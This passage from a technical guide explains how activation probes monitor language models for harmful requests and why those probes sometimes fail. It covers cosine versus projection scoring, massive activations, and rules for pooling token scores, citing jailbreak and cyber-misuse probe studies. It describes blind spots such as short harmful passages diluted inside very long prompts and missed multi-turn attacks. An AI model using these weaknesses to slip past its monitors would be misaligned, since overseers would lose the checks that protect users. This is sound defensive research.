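Subtracting the mean m from every activation is called centring. It reduces every projection onto the direction v by the same number, m·v/|v|, so the threshold has to change but the ranking stays the same. The constant b in a linear probe makes the same correction. With cosine similarity, centring can change the ranking, because it changes the lengths of different activations by different amounts.

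Centring can make cosine similarity misleading for activations close to the mean, because they end up almost zero and their angle depends on tiny differences. For example, the centred activations (0.01, 0) and (10, 0) both have a cosine of 1 with the direction (1, 0), although the first is almost exactly average. Projection avoids this problem by scoring them 0.01 and 10. In a real model, an activation has thousands of other entries, which will usually add enough length to keep such a cosine small.

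### Anisotropy and rogue dimensions

Anisotropy is the tendency of a model's activations to point in similar directions. Ethayarajh (2019) measured it as the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen pairs of tokens. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) repeated this measurement on Wikipedia text. In layer 11 of XLNet, an early transformer model, the average was 0.98, so even unrelated words looked almost identical by cosine similarity. The average was between 0.10 and 0.13 for two older systems that give each word a single fixed vector.

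Timkey and van Schijndel split the average cosine similarity into the contributions of the 768 coordinates. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, a single coordinate, which they call a rogue dimension, supplied about 99% of the average. In the final layer, the largest rogue dimension had a mean of 180, while the other coordinates averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. The square of 180 is 32,400, and the squares of the other 767 entries add up to about 460, so that one coordinate accounts for nearly all of the activation's length.

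A large coordinate that never varies shrinks every cosine by a similar factor and leaves their order mostly intact, but one that varies can change the order. Timkey and van Schijndel tested which was happening by removing the dominant coordinates and checking whether the new cosines still predicted the old ones. In XLNet's final layer, cosines computed without one coordinate explained only 3% of the variation in the originals. In its embedding layer, before the model has processed the text, removing one coordinate made almost no difference.

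When the coordinates that dominated the cosine were set to zero in the final layer of GPT-2 or XLNet, the predicted words barely changed. These rogue dimensions mostly tracked punctuation and the token's position in the text, which are poor evidence of unwanted behaviour.

These experiments compared the activations of two tokens, while a monitor compares an activation with a fixed direction. A rogue dimension can dominate the monitor's dot product only if the direction has a sizeable entry in that dimension. Otherwise, it affects the cosine only by making the activation longer. For example, the activation (3, 4, 0) has a cosine of 0.60 with the direction v = (1, 0, 0). Changing the third coordinate to 100 lowers the cosine to 0.03 but leaves the projection onto v at 3.

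### Massive activations

Later models contain even more extreme values. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports an entry of 2,622 at a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, where the median entry had a magnitude of 0.2. (The paper uses "activation" to mean a single entry of the vector.) In this model, the extreme values occur in the same two coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break.

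One very large entry greatly reduces the cosine for a given projection. If all 4,096 entries at an ordinary token had a magnitude of 0.4, the activation's length would be about 26, and a projection of 5 would give a cosine of about 0.2. At a token with an entry of 2,622, the same projection would give a cosine below 0.002.

A monitor can avoid the problem by skipping those few tokens. If it included them in an average over the message, the cosine of the average would depend on the message's length, because an entry of 2,622 adds 262 to the average of a 10-token message but only 26 to that of a 100-token message.

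These large values distort a projection unless the direction's entry in the same coordinate is near zero. Sun and colleagues found that the largest value changed little from one text to another, with a mean of about 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141. That standard deviation is small relative to the mean but hundreds of times larger than a typical entry. If a developer used 100 examples per class and recorded activations at such a token, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 20 between the class averages in that coordinate, which would dominate a difference-in-means direction.

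The size of the largest activations varies widely between models. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) reports no massive activations in OLMo-2-7B. In Gemma-3, some values exceed the range of float16, a common 16-bit number format whose limit is about 65,500. Computing a cosine in float16 can overflow even when the activations themselves fit, because the calculation squares each entry and the square of 300 is already 90,000.

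Sun and colleagues concluded that massive activations are essential to a model because setting four of them to zero ruined LLaMA2-7B. Owen and colleagues confirmed this for some models but not for others. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 7 to over 18,000 in LLaMA-3.2-3B but only from 6.08 to 6.23 in Phi-4. For a monitor, the presence of massive activations matters more than whether the model needs them, because they distort cosine similarity either way.

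Skipping a few tokens does not help if a coordinate is large at nearly every token. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found such coordinates in all four recent models they examined in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*. Two of the models, GPT-OSS and Qwen3-Next, showed no prominent massive activations. The largest value in Qwen3-Next was only 38.5, but one coordinate was consistently larger than the rest.

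### What normalisation layers change

Qiu and colleagues argue that models use these large coordinates to control the scale of everything else. The mechanism involves RMSNorm, a step that many language models apply before each attention or feed-forward computation. It divides every entry of the activation by the root mean square of all the entries, r, and then multiplies each entry by its own learned weight g:

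hᵢ → gᵢhᵢ / r, where r = |h| / √d

RMSNorm divides an activation by its root mean square, which grows in proportion to the activation's length, so the next computation receives the same input for (3, 4) and (6, 8). This is an argument for cosine similarity, which also gives them the same score. If all of RMSNorm's weights were 1, a projection taken after it would equal √d times the cosine taken before it, where d is the number of entries, so both scores would rank cases identically. With 4,096 entries, a cosine of 0.05 would correspond to a projection of 3.2.

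However, the weights are not all 1. Qiu and colleagues found that the largest coordinates have much smaller weights than average, 0.006 compared with 1 in one example. The large coordinate therefore shrinks all the other entries by increasing r, but contributes little itself.

Applying weights of 1, 1 and 0.006 to (3, 4, 100) gives (3, 4, 0.6), and the cosine with (1, 0, 0) returns to 0.60. Dividing by r, which is 57.8, reduces the projection to 0.05. Without the large coordinate, r would be 2.9 and the projection would be 1.04. A projection is therefore robust to a large coordinate if the hook records the raw residual stream, but not if it records the activation after RMSNorm. Cosine similarity is robust only after RMSNorm. The developer therefore has to record activations for training and live scoring at exactly the same place.

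Large coordinates may become less common in future models. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces massive activations to the RMSNorm and feed-forward weights of one layer. Qiu and colleagues added a small learned gate after RMSNorm in a model with 2 billion parameters, which let the model control the scale directly. The largest value fell from 2,800 to 430, and the model predicted text slightly better. Capping values during training worked less well, and the standard model failed to train with a cap of 100. A cosine threshold chosen for a model with large coordinates would probably be wrong for a successor without them.

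### Centring, standardising and whitening

Centring removes a shared offset but does not change how much each coordinate varies. Standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so no coordinate dominates just because it varies a lot.

Timkey and van Schijndel tested these corrections by comparing cosines with people's ratings of how similar pairs of words are. Standardising improved the match most consistently. Centring alone helped in most cases but failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions vary greatly. These results support standardising before taking a cosine, but the tests only covered word meanings, so they don't show how much it would improve a monitor.

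Whitening also removes correlations between coordinates. It replaces h with

h′ = Σ^(−1/2)(h − m)

where Σ is the within-class covariance matrix used to compute the discriminant direction. Afterwards, the activations within a class vary equally in every direction.

Suppose two coordinates each have a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. Standardising does nothing, since both variances are already 1. The activations vary much more along the diagonal (1, 1), where the variance is 1.9, than along (1, −1), where it is 0.1. Whitening shrinks the activations along the first diagonal by a factor of 1.38 and stretches them along the second by a factor of 3.16, so a behaviour that shows up as a small change along the second becomes much easier to detect.

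If the developer whitens both the activations and the difference in means, the projection ranks cases in the same order as the discriminant direction does on the original activations. It therefore has the same weakness when there are few examples, and adding a constant λ to the variances is again the remedy.

Standardising and whitening can be seen as different choices of inner product, the rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number. The general form is hᵀMv, where h is the activation, v is the direction, and the matrix M sets how much each coordinate, or combination of coordinates, counts. M is the identity matrix for the ordinary dot product, a diagonal matrix of inverse variances for standardising, and the inverse covariance matrix Σ⁻¹ for whitening. Lengths and angles depend on M, so the cosine between h and v is defined only once the developer has chosen the inner product and the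 point treated as zero.

A probe trained on standardised activations is still a linear probe on the original ones. The developer can therefore divide each weight by the corresponding standard deviation, adjust b, and score the raw activation, instead of standardising each new activation as Bajwa and Poesio do. A weight of 1 on a coordinate with a standard deviation of 100 becomes 0.01, which keeps that coordinate from dominating the score.

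### Cosines that depend on arbitrary scales

In some models, training does not determine the cosine similarity between embeddings at all. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus proved this in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) for a type of linear model used in recommender systems. The model gives each user and each item a vector, and predicts the user's interest in the item from their dot product.

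For example, suppose two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a user has the vector (2, 1). The predictions are 3 and 1, and the cosine between the items is 0. If we multiply the first coordinate of every item by 3 and divide the first coordinate of every user by 3, the items become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and the user becomes (⅔, 1). The predictions are still 3 and 1, but the cosine between the items is now 0.8. Under one common training objective, both versions are equally good solutions, so the data don't determine the cosine. Under another objective, which penalises the user and item vectors separately, the cosine is unique, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether it is the best measure of similarity.

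The projection onto a difference in means also depends on the scale of the coordinates, unless the developer standardises or whitens the activations first. Rescaling leaves a recommender's predictions unchanged when the user and item coordinates change in opposite ways. A trained probe can adapt similarly, because if a coordinate of the activations triples, dividing its weight by 3 gives the same output. But a difference in means is computed from the activations themselves, so when a coordinate triples, its entries in the activation h and the mean difference v both triple, and its contribution to their dot product becomes nine times as large.

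Steck and colleagues expect similar or larger problems in deep networks, but their proof covers only linear models. In a transformer, RMSNorm limits how freely coordinates can be rescaled, because enlarging one changes the number that all the others are divided by. Still, when Qiu and colleagues gave their model a learned scale for each coordinate just before RMSNorm, the model's largest activation fell from 2,800 to 640 with almost no change in how well it predicted text. So two models that predict text about equally well can have very different raw activations, and probably different cosine similarities.

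### A cosine test that switches refusal on

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, used a cosine test to decide when a model should refuse. The system adds a refusal vector to the model's activations only if the prompt matches a condition vector c, such as one for harmful requests. They computed c as the first principal component of centred activations from harmful and harmless prompts.

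Their formula projects h onto c, which gives the vector (h·c/|c|²)c, and then takes the cosine between h and that vector. The result is the absolute value of the cosine between h and c, so it is never negative. With c = (1, 0), the activations (3, 4) and (−3, 4) both score 0.60, although their components along c have opposite signs. In practice, the researchers also squeeze each entry of the projected vector into the range from −1 to 1, which changes the scores somewhat.

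A search over layers, thresholds and the two possible comparisons (above or below) selected the rule that best separated the training prompts. For three of the seven models tested on harmful prompts, that rule was to refuse when the score was below the threshold, because harmful prompts tended to match the harmfulness vector less closely than harmless prompts did. For example, in Hermes 2 Pro, a model based on Llama 3, the system refuses when the score at layer 7 is below 0.048.

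The missing sign and an offset could explain this. Lee, Padhi and colleagues centred the activations when they computed c, but the scoring formula uses uncentred h. If harmful prompts had a signed cosine of +0.02 and harmless ones −0.08, dropping the sign would give the harmless prompts higher scores. The search can correct for this by reversing the comparison, but it can't separate cases at +0.05 from cases at −0.05, which a signed projection could do.

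The method nevertheless worked well in testing. In Hermes 2 Pro, it raised the refusal rate from 19% to 83% on 450 harmful prompts, and only from 1.0% to 2.4% on 500 harmless ones. Adding the refusal vector to every prompt produced refusal rates of 98% on the harmful prompts and 92% on the harmless ones. If the cosine test was no more likely to fire on prompts that the model would have refused anyway, these figures imply that it fired on about 81% of the harmful prompts and 1.5% of the harmless ones.

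Detection would probably be harder on live traffic. The harmless prompts came from a general instruction dataset and included requests such as naming two countries that use the euro, so few of them resembled harmful ones. The harmful training prompts were machine-written variations on prompts from the same benchmark that supplied the test prompts.

### Why a cosine is not a probability

The cosine threshold for detecting a behaviour varies between models, and a cosine of 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance of the behaviour. In the conditional steering experiments, the selected thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.558. Useful thresholds for the model Hermes 2 Pro lay between 0 and 0.1, while the harmfulness test for Zephyr worked best between 0.4 and 0.6. A score of 0.3 would therefore be well above the useful thresholds for Hermes 2 Pro but below those for Zephyr.

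A cosine similarity as low as 0.05 can be meaningful, because random directions in thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular. But real activations aren't random directions, since they share an offset, so the developer needs to compare the score with scores on harmless text.

Cosines from different layers are not comparable, because each layer has its own direction, offset and large coordinates. In XLNet, the average cosine between unrelated tokens rose from 0.89 at layer 10 to 0.98 at layer 11. Within Hermes 2 Pro, the steering system needed separate thresholds for sexual content, legal advice, hate speech, crime and health, at three layers.

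One way to compare scores across layers is to measure how many standard deviations each score lies above its layer's average for harmless text. As an invented example, suppose cosine similarities for harmless text average 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.01 at one layer, and 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.04 at another. Then a score of 0.05 at the first layer is 3 standard deviations above average, and a score of 0.56 at the second is 1.5 standard deviations above.

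Logistic regression produces a probability, but only for data with the same mix of cases as the training set. If half the training examples were harmful, an output of 0.9 means a 90% probability of harm in data with that mix. In traffic where one request in 1,000 is harmful, the same evidence gives a probability of about 0.9%. Projections can't be read as probabilities, and their zero point is arbitrary. Bajwa and Poesio warn that no threshold carries over from one kind of direction to another, because logistic regression scores centre on zero and raw mean-difference projections do not.

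### Cosine similarity in jailbroken prompts

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, used cosine similarity to study whether jailbreaks make a model represent a request as less harmful. They computed a harmfulness vector from 352 harmful questions and harmless versions of them, which ChatGPT wrote using mostly the same words. They then measured the vector's cosine similarity with each token's activation in a middle layer.

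When Vicuna 13B, an open chat model, was given a plain harmful question, the cosine similarity started very low and rose sharply towards the end of the question. It stayed high at the start of the refusal and then fell. In successful jailbreaks, the cosine similarity at the end of the instruction was much lower. Most of the four models showed this reduction, but it was weak in MPT 7B.

A larger drop did not consistently mean a more successful jailbreak. In Vicuna 13B, hiding the request among poetry-writing tasks caused one of the largest drops but succeeded only 33% of the time. In Qwen 14B, asking the model to play an "evil confidant" caused a fairly small drop and succeeded 97% of the time. A monitor using this cosine might therefore still catch some very effective jailbreaks, but Ball and colleagues did not set a threshold or measure false alarms.

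Ball and colleagues interpret the lower cosine as suppression of harmfulness. The cosine could also fall because the jailbreak adds other content and makes the activation longer. If the activation changes from (3, 4) to (3, 12), its cosine with (1, 0) falls from 0.60 to 0.24, although the harmfulness component is still 3. The lengths may not change much in practice, since they compare activations at the same formatting token. Reporting the projection would show whether the harmfulness component itself fell.

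Activations at the end-of-instruction marker may reflect refusal more than harmfulness, so Ball and colleagues repeated the analysis with a vector averaged over all tokens of the instruction. They reached similar conclusions, though the reductions were smaller in every model except MPT 7B.

### Choosing between the scores

Cosine and projection can both work as detectors, but none of these studies compares them using the same direction and the same examples. Lee, Padhi and colleagues chose cosine to compare direction rather than magnitude, but they report no results for projection. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) uses projection for a similar switch, and fits a logistic regression boundary to the projections to decide when to steer. From the early layers onwards, the projections almost completely separated dismissive activations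 from compassionate ones, while dishonest and honest ones still overlapped. Projection is also the usual score for persona vectors.

The closest thing to a direct comparison concerns text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) tested how well these vectors capture the similarity of two physical measurements. A linear probe trained on the differences between vectors agreed with the correct ranking better than cosine similarity did. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, cosine scored 35.7 and the probe 48.1 for one model, and 37.3 and 39.7 for another. But the probe learned from labelled examples and cosine did not, so the gain may come entirely from training and is little evidence of whether dividing by |h| helps or hurts.

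A trained probe is the sensible default when there are enough labelled examples, because training can correct for offsets and give less weight to noisy coordinates. If only a difference in means is available, projection on the raw residual stream is usually safer, provided that the direction has no large entries in the extreme coordinates. Cosine similarity makes more sense when activation lengths vary for reasons unrelated to the behaviour, and it works best on standardised activations. It is also the natural way to compare two directions, because their lengths have no meaning.

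The developer can choose between cosine similarity and projection by testing both, since computing the cosine from the projection takes only the activation's length and one division. A fair test would score the same held-out examples both ways, before and after standardising, and compare recall at the false positive rate the developer can accept. It should include both long and short messages, where the two scores are likely to differ most.

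## Combining token scores over a conversation

A projection or probe gives one score per token, but the operator needs one decision about a whole message or conversation. A short request produces perhaps 200 scores, and a prompt containing several code repositories can produce hundreds of thousands. The rule for combining these scores determines which attacks the monitor misses and which harmless texts it flags.

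### Six rules

Write zₜ for the score of token t, n for the number of tokens and S for the combined score. The simplest rule keeps only the last token's score:

S = zₙ

It fails when the last activation no longer carries the signal, for example because a long harmless passage follows the harmful request.

The mean uses every token equally:

S = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ) / n

One odd token barely changes the mean of a long text. But a short harmful passage barely changes it either, which is called dilution.

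The maximum has the opposite strengths and weaknesses:

S = max(z₁, z₂, …, zₙ)

It catches a harmful passage of any length, but a single harmless token with a high score is enough to cause a false alarm.

A sliding-window mean is a compromise. It averages the most recent M scores at each token and then takes the highest of these averages:

mₜ = (1/M) ∑ zₜ₋ₖ, for k = 0 to M − 1

S = max mₜ

It can miss a harmful passage much shorter than the window.

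An exponential moving average also favours recent tokens, but older scores fade gradually instead of dropping out:

eₜ = αzₜ + (1 − α)eₜ₋₁

S = max eₜ

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, the latest four tokens supply 94% of the average, so stray tokens often cause false alarms. With a smaller α, the average is smoother but responds more slowly.

Attention-weighted scoring learns which tokens should count. Training produces a second vector q alongside the direction, and each token's weight depends on the dot product of q with its activation hₜ:

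aₜ = exp(q·hₜ)

S = ∑aₜzₜ / ∑aₜ

Training can give informative tokens far more weight than the rest. However, the weights across the whole text add up to a fixed total, so enough harmless tokens can still outweigh a harmful passage.

All of these rules can run as the text arrives. The exponential moving average stores only one number, while a window stores its last M scores. For attention, Kramár and colleagues point out that the monitor can store the current average A and the total weight so far. If the new token has score z and its weight is a fraction β of the updated total weight, the new average is A + β(z − A).

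### Dilution and stray tokens

Suppose a monitor averages token scores and raises an alarm when the mean is above 0. Each harmless token scores −2, and each token in a 20-token harmful passage scores +6. In a text of 50 tokens, the mean is (20×6 − 30×2)/50 = +1.2, so the monitor raises an alarm. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the mean is (20×6 − 980×2)/1,000 = −1.84, so the monitor misses the same passage. The highest mean over any 10-token window is +6 in both texts, so a monitor using that score would catch the passage in both.

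Suppose a harmless text of 1,000 tokens contains one token that scores +6, while the rest score −2. An exponential moving average with α = 0.5 jumps to 0.5×6 + 0.5×(−2) = +2 and raises a false alarm. The average over a 16-token window rises only to (6 − 15×2)/16 = −1.5.

The table compares the rules on these three texts. It assumes that each text ends harmlessly and that the attention probe gives a high-scoring token 20 times the weight of a harmless one.

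| Rule | Harmful passage in 50 tokens | Harmful passage in 1,000 tokens | One stray token in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Mean | +1.2 | −1.84 | −1.99 |
| Maximum | +6 | +6 | +6 |
| 10-token window | +6 | +6 | −1.2 |
| 16-token window | +6 | +6 | −1.5 |
| Moving average, α = 0.5 | +6 | +6 | +2 |
| Attention | +5.4 | +0.3 | −1.8 |

Only the windows and attention get all three right, and attention does so narrowly. In a text of 900,000 tokens, attention's score for the harmful passage would be almost exactly −2. The windows do well partly because the harmful passage is longer than the windows. A harmful passage of three tokens would score −0.5 in a 16-token window, and the monitor would miss it.

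The moving average does badly here because its α is too large. With α = 0.1, the stray token would raise the average only to −1.2, the same as with the 10-token window, and the 20-token passage would still raise it to +5.

Rules that take a maximum also tend to raise more false alarms as texts get longer, since every extra token is another chance to cross the threshold. If one harmless token in 100,000 scores above the threshold, and token scores are independent, such a rule flags 0.5% of harmless 500-token texts and more than 99.9% of harmless 900,000-token texts. Neighbouring tokens in real text have correlated scores, so the increase would be slower, but a threshold chosen on short texts can still be far too low for long ones.

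### Matching the direction to the rule

A direction fitted for one way of combining token scores may not work with another. Sadeghi and Becker used directions fitted at the last token to score every token of a text. Taking the maximum of these scores gave a lower AUROC than scoring the last token alone in every case they tested. Taking the mean raised the AUROC for sentiment by 0.006 to 0.015, but the difference was not statistically significant. They didn't refit the directions on all the tokens, so the maximum may have done worse because directions fitted at the last token don't transfer well to the others.

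Developers must also choose whether to combine the scores or the activations. With a linear probe, averaging either one gives the same result, because the score of the average activation equals the average of the scores. Bajwa and Poesio average the scores, which also lets them show which words scored highest. With the maximum, the two choices can give different results. For example, with the direction (1, −1), the token activations (5, 0) and (0, 5) score 5 and −5, so the maximum score is 5. Taking the maximum of each entry first gives the activation (5, 5), which scores 0.

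*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) studied how to detect whether sentences concern environmental, social or governance topics. Taking the maximum token score in each sentence worked best for social and governance topics, and using the last token's score worked best for environmental ones. The paper suggests that the environmental task was easy enough for the last token to summarise the sentence, while the harder tasks depended on strong signals in a few tokens. This is plausible, but sentences are too short to reveal much about dilution.

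### Cyber misuse probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues tested rules for combining token scores on prompts of very different lengths. They trained their Gemini 2.5 Flash probes on 3,175 examples, including 1,928 short attacks but only 41 multi-turn attacks, where a conversation starts innocently and becomes malicious over several turns.

No prompt appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets, and the test prompts were also of different kinds from the training prompts. For ordinary traffic, the researchers trained on requests from one Google product and tested on coding requests from another. Long prompts, known jailbreaks and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories appeared only in the test sets.

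To make the long prompts, the researchers surrounded a short request with code repositories. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the attacks, the request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. Of the 2,147 long attacks, 1,711 reused requests from the training data, so the researchers kept only the other 436.

The two linear probes in the study share the same training and differ only in how they combine scores. One takes the mean and the other takes the highest value of a moving average with α = 0.5. The remaining probes first pass each activation through a small neural network and then use several "heads", each with its own learned vectors:

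- The attention probe computes an attention-weighted average for each head and adds up the results.
- MultiMax replaces each average with the highest score that the head gives to any token.
- The rolling attention probe computes attention-weighted averages within 10-token windows and takes the highest. Kramár and colleagues selected this one for further experiments.
- AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, searched about 2,500 designs. Its final design uses both the highest and the lowest value across the tokens.

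The researchers trained each design 100 times from different random starting values and kept the version with the lowest validation error. They also chose each threshold on validation data, giving the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. The table gives error rates in per cent, and the last column is their weighted average over all nine test sets, including three not shown.

| Detector | Harmless long prompts flagged | Harmless security chats flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Weighted error |
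|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 0.5 | 8.2 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 6.18 |
| Linear, moving average | 13.6 | 75.4 | 11.4 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 8.63 |
| Attention | 0.0 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 2.4 | 3.53 |
| MultiMax | 7.8 | 3.3 | 15.3 | 0.4 | 30.5 | 5.2 | 5.35 |
| Rolling attention (selected) | 1.2 | 11.5 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.4 | 2.64 |
| AlphaEvolve | 1.7 | 6.6 | 9.7 | 4.8 | 32.1 | 11.3 | 2.53 |
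| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.2 | 4.9 | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 3.3 | 2.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 0.7 | 19.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 8.7 | 2.04 |

The mean linear probe missed almost every long attack, as expected from the dilution example. The attention probe missed 87.9% of them and flagged none of the harmless long prompts, so its problem in these results was missed attacks, although Kramár and colleagues write that attention "suffers from overtriggering on long contexts".

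They also write that their best probe outperforms all the language-model classifiers. That does not match the weighted errors either, because Gemini 2.5 Flash (2.04%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.21%) had lower errors than any probe. The probes are still impressive for their cost, which was less than a ten-thousandth of the language models' cost.

### Why no design won everywhere

The linear probe with a moving average caught 98% of long attacks and 95% of multi-turn attacks, but it flagged 75% of harmless security chats. These chats discuss cybersecurity over several turns without becoming malicious, so they probably contain many short passages that look like part of an attack. A rule that flags a conversation for any such passage will catch escalating attacks, but it will also flag ordinary security discussions. Averaging over the whole conversation reduces these false alarms, but it also makes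 a malicious turn among harmless ones harder to detect.

Using the same threshold for every length makes this worse. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold using short prompts, and the maximum over a much longer text will tend to be higher. Adding heads can also make the problem worse. MultiMax with its default of 10 heads flagged 7.8% of harmless long prompts, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82.1%. Each head can pick a different token, so the total may combine extreme scores from unrelated parts of the text.

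Kramár and colleagues suspect that no design performed best because they tested on more varied data than earlier studies did, and because cyberattacks resemble legitimate security work and ordinary programming. The training data may also have contributed, since it included only 41 multi-turn attacks. The only probes that missed fewer than a fifth of multi-turn attacks also flagged large numbers of harmless chats.

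Some of the differences are also too small to mean much. The rates for harmless security chats are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests the test contained only 61 of them. If so, the gap between the rolling attention probe and AlphaEvolve is three conversations. When the researchers resampled their training runs, the rolling attention probe beat both linear probes every time and plain attention more than 99.6% of the time, but AlphaEvolve only 51% of the time.

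The linear and attention probes differ in more than their combining rule, because the attention probes also contain a small neural network. The linear probes may also have been poorly trained. On a separate group of public datasets, a linear probe trained with the same settings had a median AUROC of 0.814, while logistic regression from an earlier study reached 0.944. Kramár and colleagues attribute this gap to settings tuned for larger probes. Better training might therefore reduce the linear probe's 13.7% miss rate on short attacks, but it probably would not make averaging scores over 900,000 tokens effective.

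Training on long prompts cut the share of long attacks that the attention probe missed from 87.9% to 1.3%, but it took 22 times as much compute. The rolling attention probe did nearly as well without any long training examples, which is the strongest evidence that the rule for combining token scores should be chosen carefully. AlphaEvolve's result is weaker evidence because its search used long prompts to compare candidate designs.

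The mean can still be the best rule when texts are short or the harm runs all the way through. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) compared four probes on answers written by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. On complete answers, the mean had the highest AUROC, 0.982, compared with 0.972 for the last token, 0.971 for a rolling mean and 0.965 for attention. When they scored the answers as the model wrote them, the rolling mean did best, catching 91.3% of harmful answers and flagging 1.7% of safe ones. The mean caught 90.8% of harmful answers but flagged 8.1% of safe ones, and the last token caught 61.8% and flagged 14.5%.

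Length can also cause errors without dilution, because a model may process long texts differently. *LongGuard* (2026) proposes two tests to separate these effects in safety classifiers. The first surrounds a short harmful sample with neutral text, so the harmful share falls as the text grows. The second repeats the harmful sample to fill the same length, so the share stays constant and any remaining errors come from length itself. The same tests would help a developer decide whether to change the combining rule or the training data.

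For a detector that compares a prompt's activations with stored examples, *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) recommends storing separate examples for short and long prompts, and reports no loss on short prompts. On long prompts, the detector worked best with activations sampled every 256 tokens. Most 20-token passages would fall between two samples, so the method presumably relies on later activations still reflecting earlier text.

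### Learning from labels for whole exchanges

A monitor that runs while the model is answering has to score each token before the answer is complete. But the training labels usually cover whole exchanges, with the user's request and the model's answer labelled together. If someone asks about the history of chemistry and then about making a nerve agent, the label "harmful" also applies to the part about history. Labelling every token separately would be slow, and often there is no clear point at which an answer becomes harmful.

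Cunningham and colleagues address this by changing how they train the probe. First, they replace each token's score with the average over the latest 16 tokens, m. Second, they compute the usual logistic loss at every position but weight the positions by their scores:

L = ∑ wₜ ℓ(y, mₜ), with wₜ = exp(mₜ/τ) / ∑ exp(mₛ/τ)

Here y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, ℓ is the logistic loss from the earlier section on computing directions, and the sum in the denominator runs over all positions s. The temperature τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on high scores. Only the highest-scoring position counts as τ approaches zero, and all positions count equally when τ is very large. Cunningham and colleagues set τ to 1.

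The weights matter most when a harmful and a harmless exchange begin with the same words. If the two outcomes are equally common, training with equal weights would push the score at every token of this shared beginning towards a 50% probability of harm, because half the exchanges are labelled harmful. This would be wrong, because the beginning is harmless in both exchanges.

Suppose a harmful exchange has 100 harmless positions that score −4, followed by 20 harmful positions that score +4. The probe scores every position correctly, but all 120 are labelled harmful. The loss is 4.02 at each harmless position and 0.02 at each harmful one, so with equal weights the average loss is 3.35. Almost all of it comes from the harmless positions, even though the probe scored them correctly.

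With the score-based weights, each harmless position has a weight proportional to e⁻⁴ = 0.018, and each harmful one a weight proportional to e⁴ = 54.6. The 100 harmless positions together get only 0.17% of the total weight, and the loss falls to 0.025. Training can therefore reduce the loss very little by raising the scores of the harmless beginning.

The same weights also produce a large loss for a confident false alarm. Suppose a harmless exchange has 119 positions that score −4 and one that scores +4. With equal weights, the loss is only 0.05, because the mistake is averaged with 119 correct scores. With the score-based weights, the mistaken position gets 96% of the weight and the loss is 3.86. This suits a live monitor, where a single alarm can stop the rest of the answer.

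The weights must take the sign of the score into account. If they depended only on the score's distance from zero, each harmless position in the first example would count as much as a harmful one. Together, the harmless positions would get 83% of the total weight, and training would again push their scores up.

This method gives the probe no information about where the harm is in an exchange. At the start of training, all the scores are close to zero, so the weights are almost equal, and the probe has to learn which positions are informative by comparing many exchanges. If a technical term is more common in harmful exchanges, the probe can learn to give high scores to that term instead of to the request.

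In live use, Cunningham and colleagues replace the 16-token window with an exponential moving average because it needs less memory. They did not try training with the moving average, so the live scores differ slightly from the scores optimised in training.

### Testing smoothing, weighting and layers

Cunningham and colleagues tested each part of the method on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get information from a model about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set every detector's threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and measured how often an attack produced a harmful answer without being flagged.

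The probe with neither smoothing nor weighting let the most attacks through. Adding either one helped, and using both worked best. A window of about 16 tokens gave the best results, and much shorter or longer windows did worse.

They also tried training on the highest score so far, which seems natural because a live monitor stops the answer at the first alarm. This did worse than the weighted loss, as did switching to it gradually during training. One likely reason is that only the highest-scoring position affects each update, so the rest of the exchange contributes little to training.

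The default probe joins the activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 into one long vector for each token, and it missed about 1.4% of attacks. Probes that used fewer layers were consistently worse. Kramár and colleagues used only one layer, so using more might lower their error rates, although they did not test this.

These tests used a fixed collection of attacks and cut off exchanges at 20,000 tokens. They support smoothing and weighting for answers of ordinary length, but they don't show whether the method would work on prompts of 900,000 tokens. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, even though all the detectors had the same false alarm rate on WildChat.

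### Requiring several high-scoring windows

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) attributes such false alarms to the weighting. Rules based on a maximum or exponential weights let a few high-scoring tokens decide the result, and harmless discussions between biologists contain many of the same terms as requests for help with a weapon. Cunningham and colleagues had already included a good deal of harmless scientific text in their training data, so He, Sel and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, changed the rule rather than the training data.

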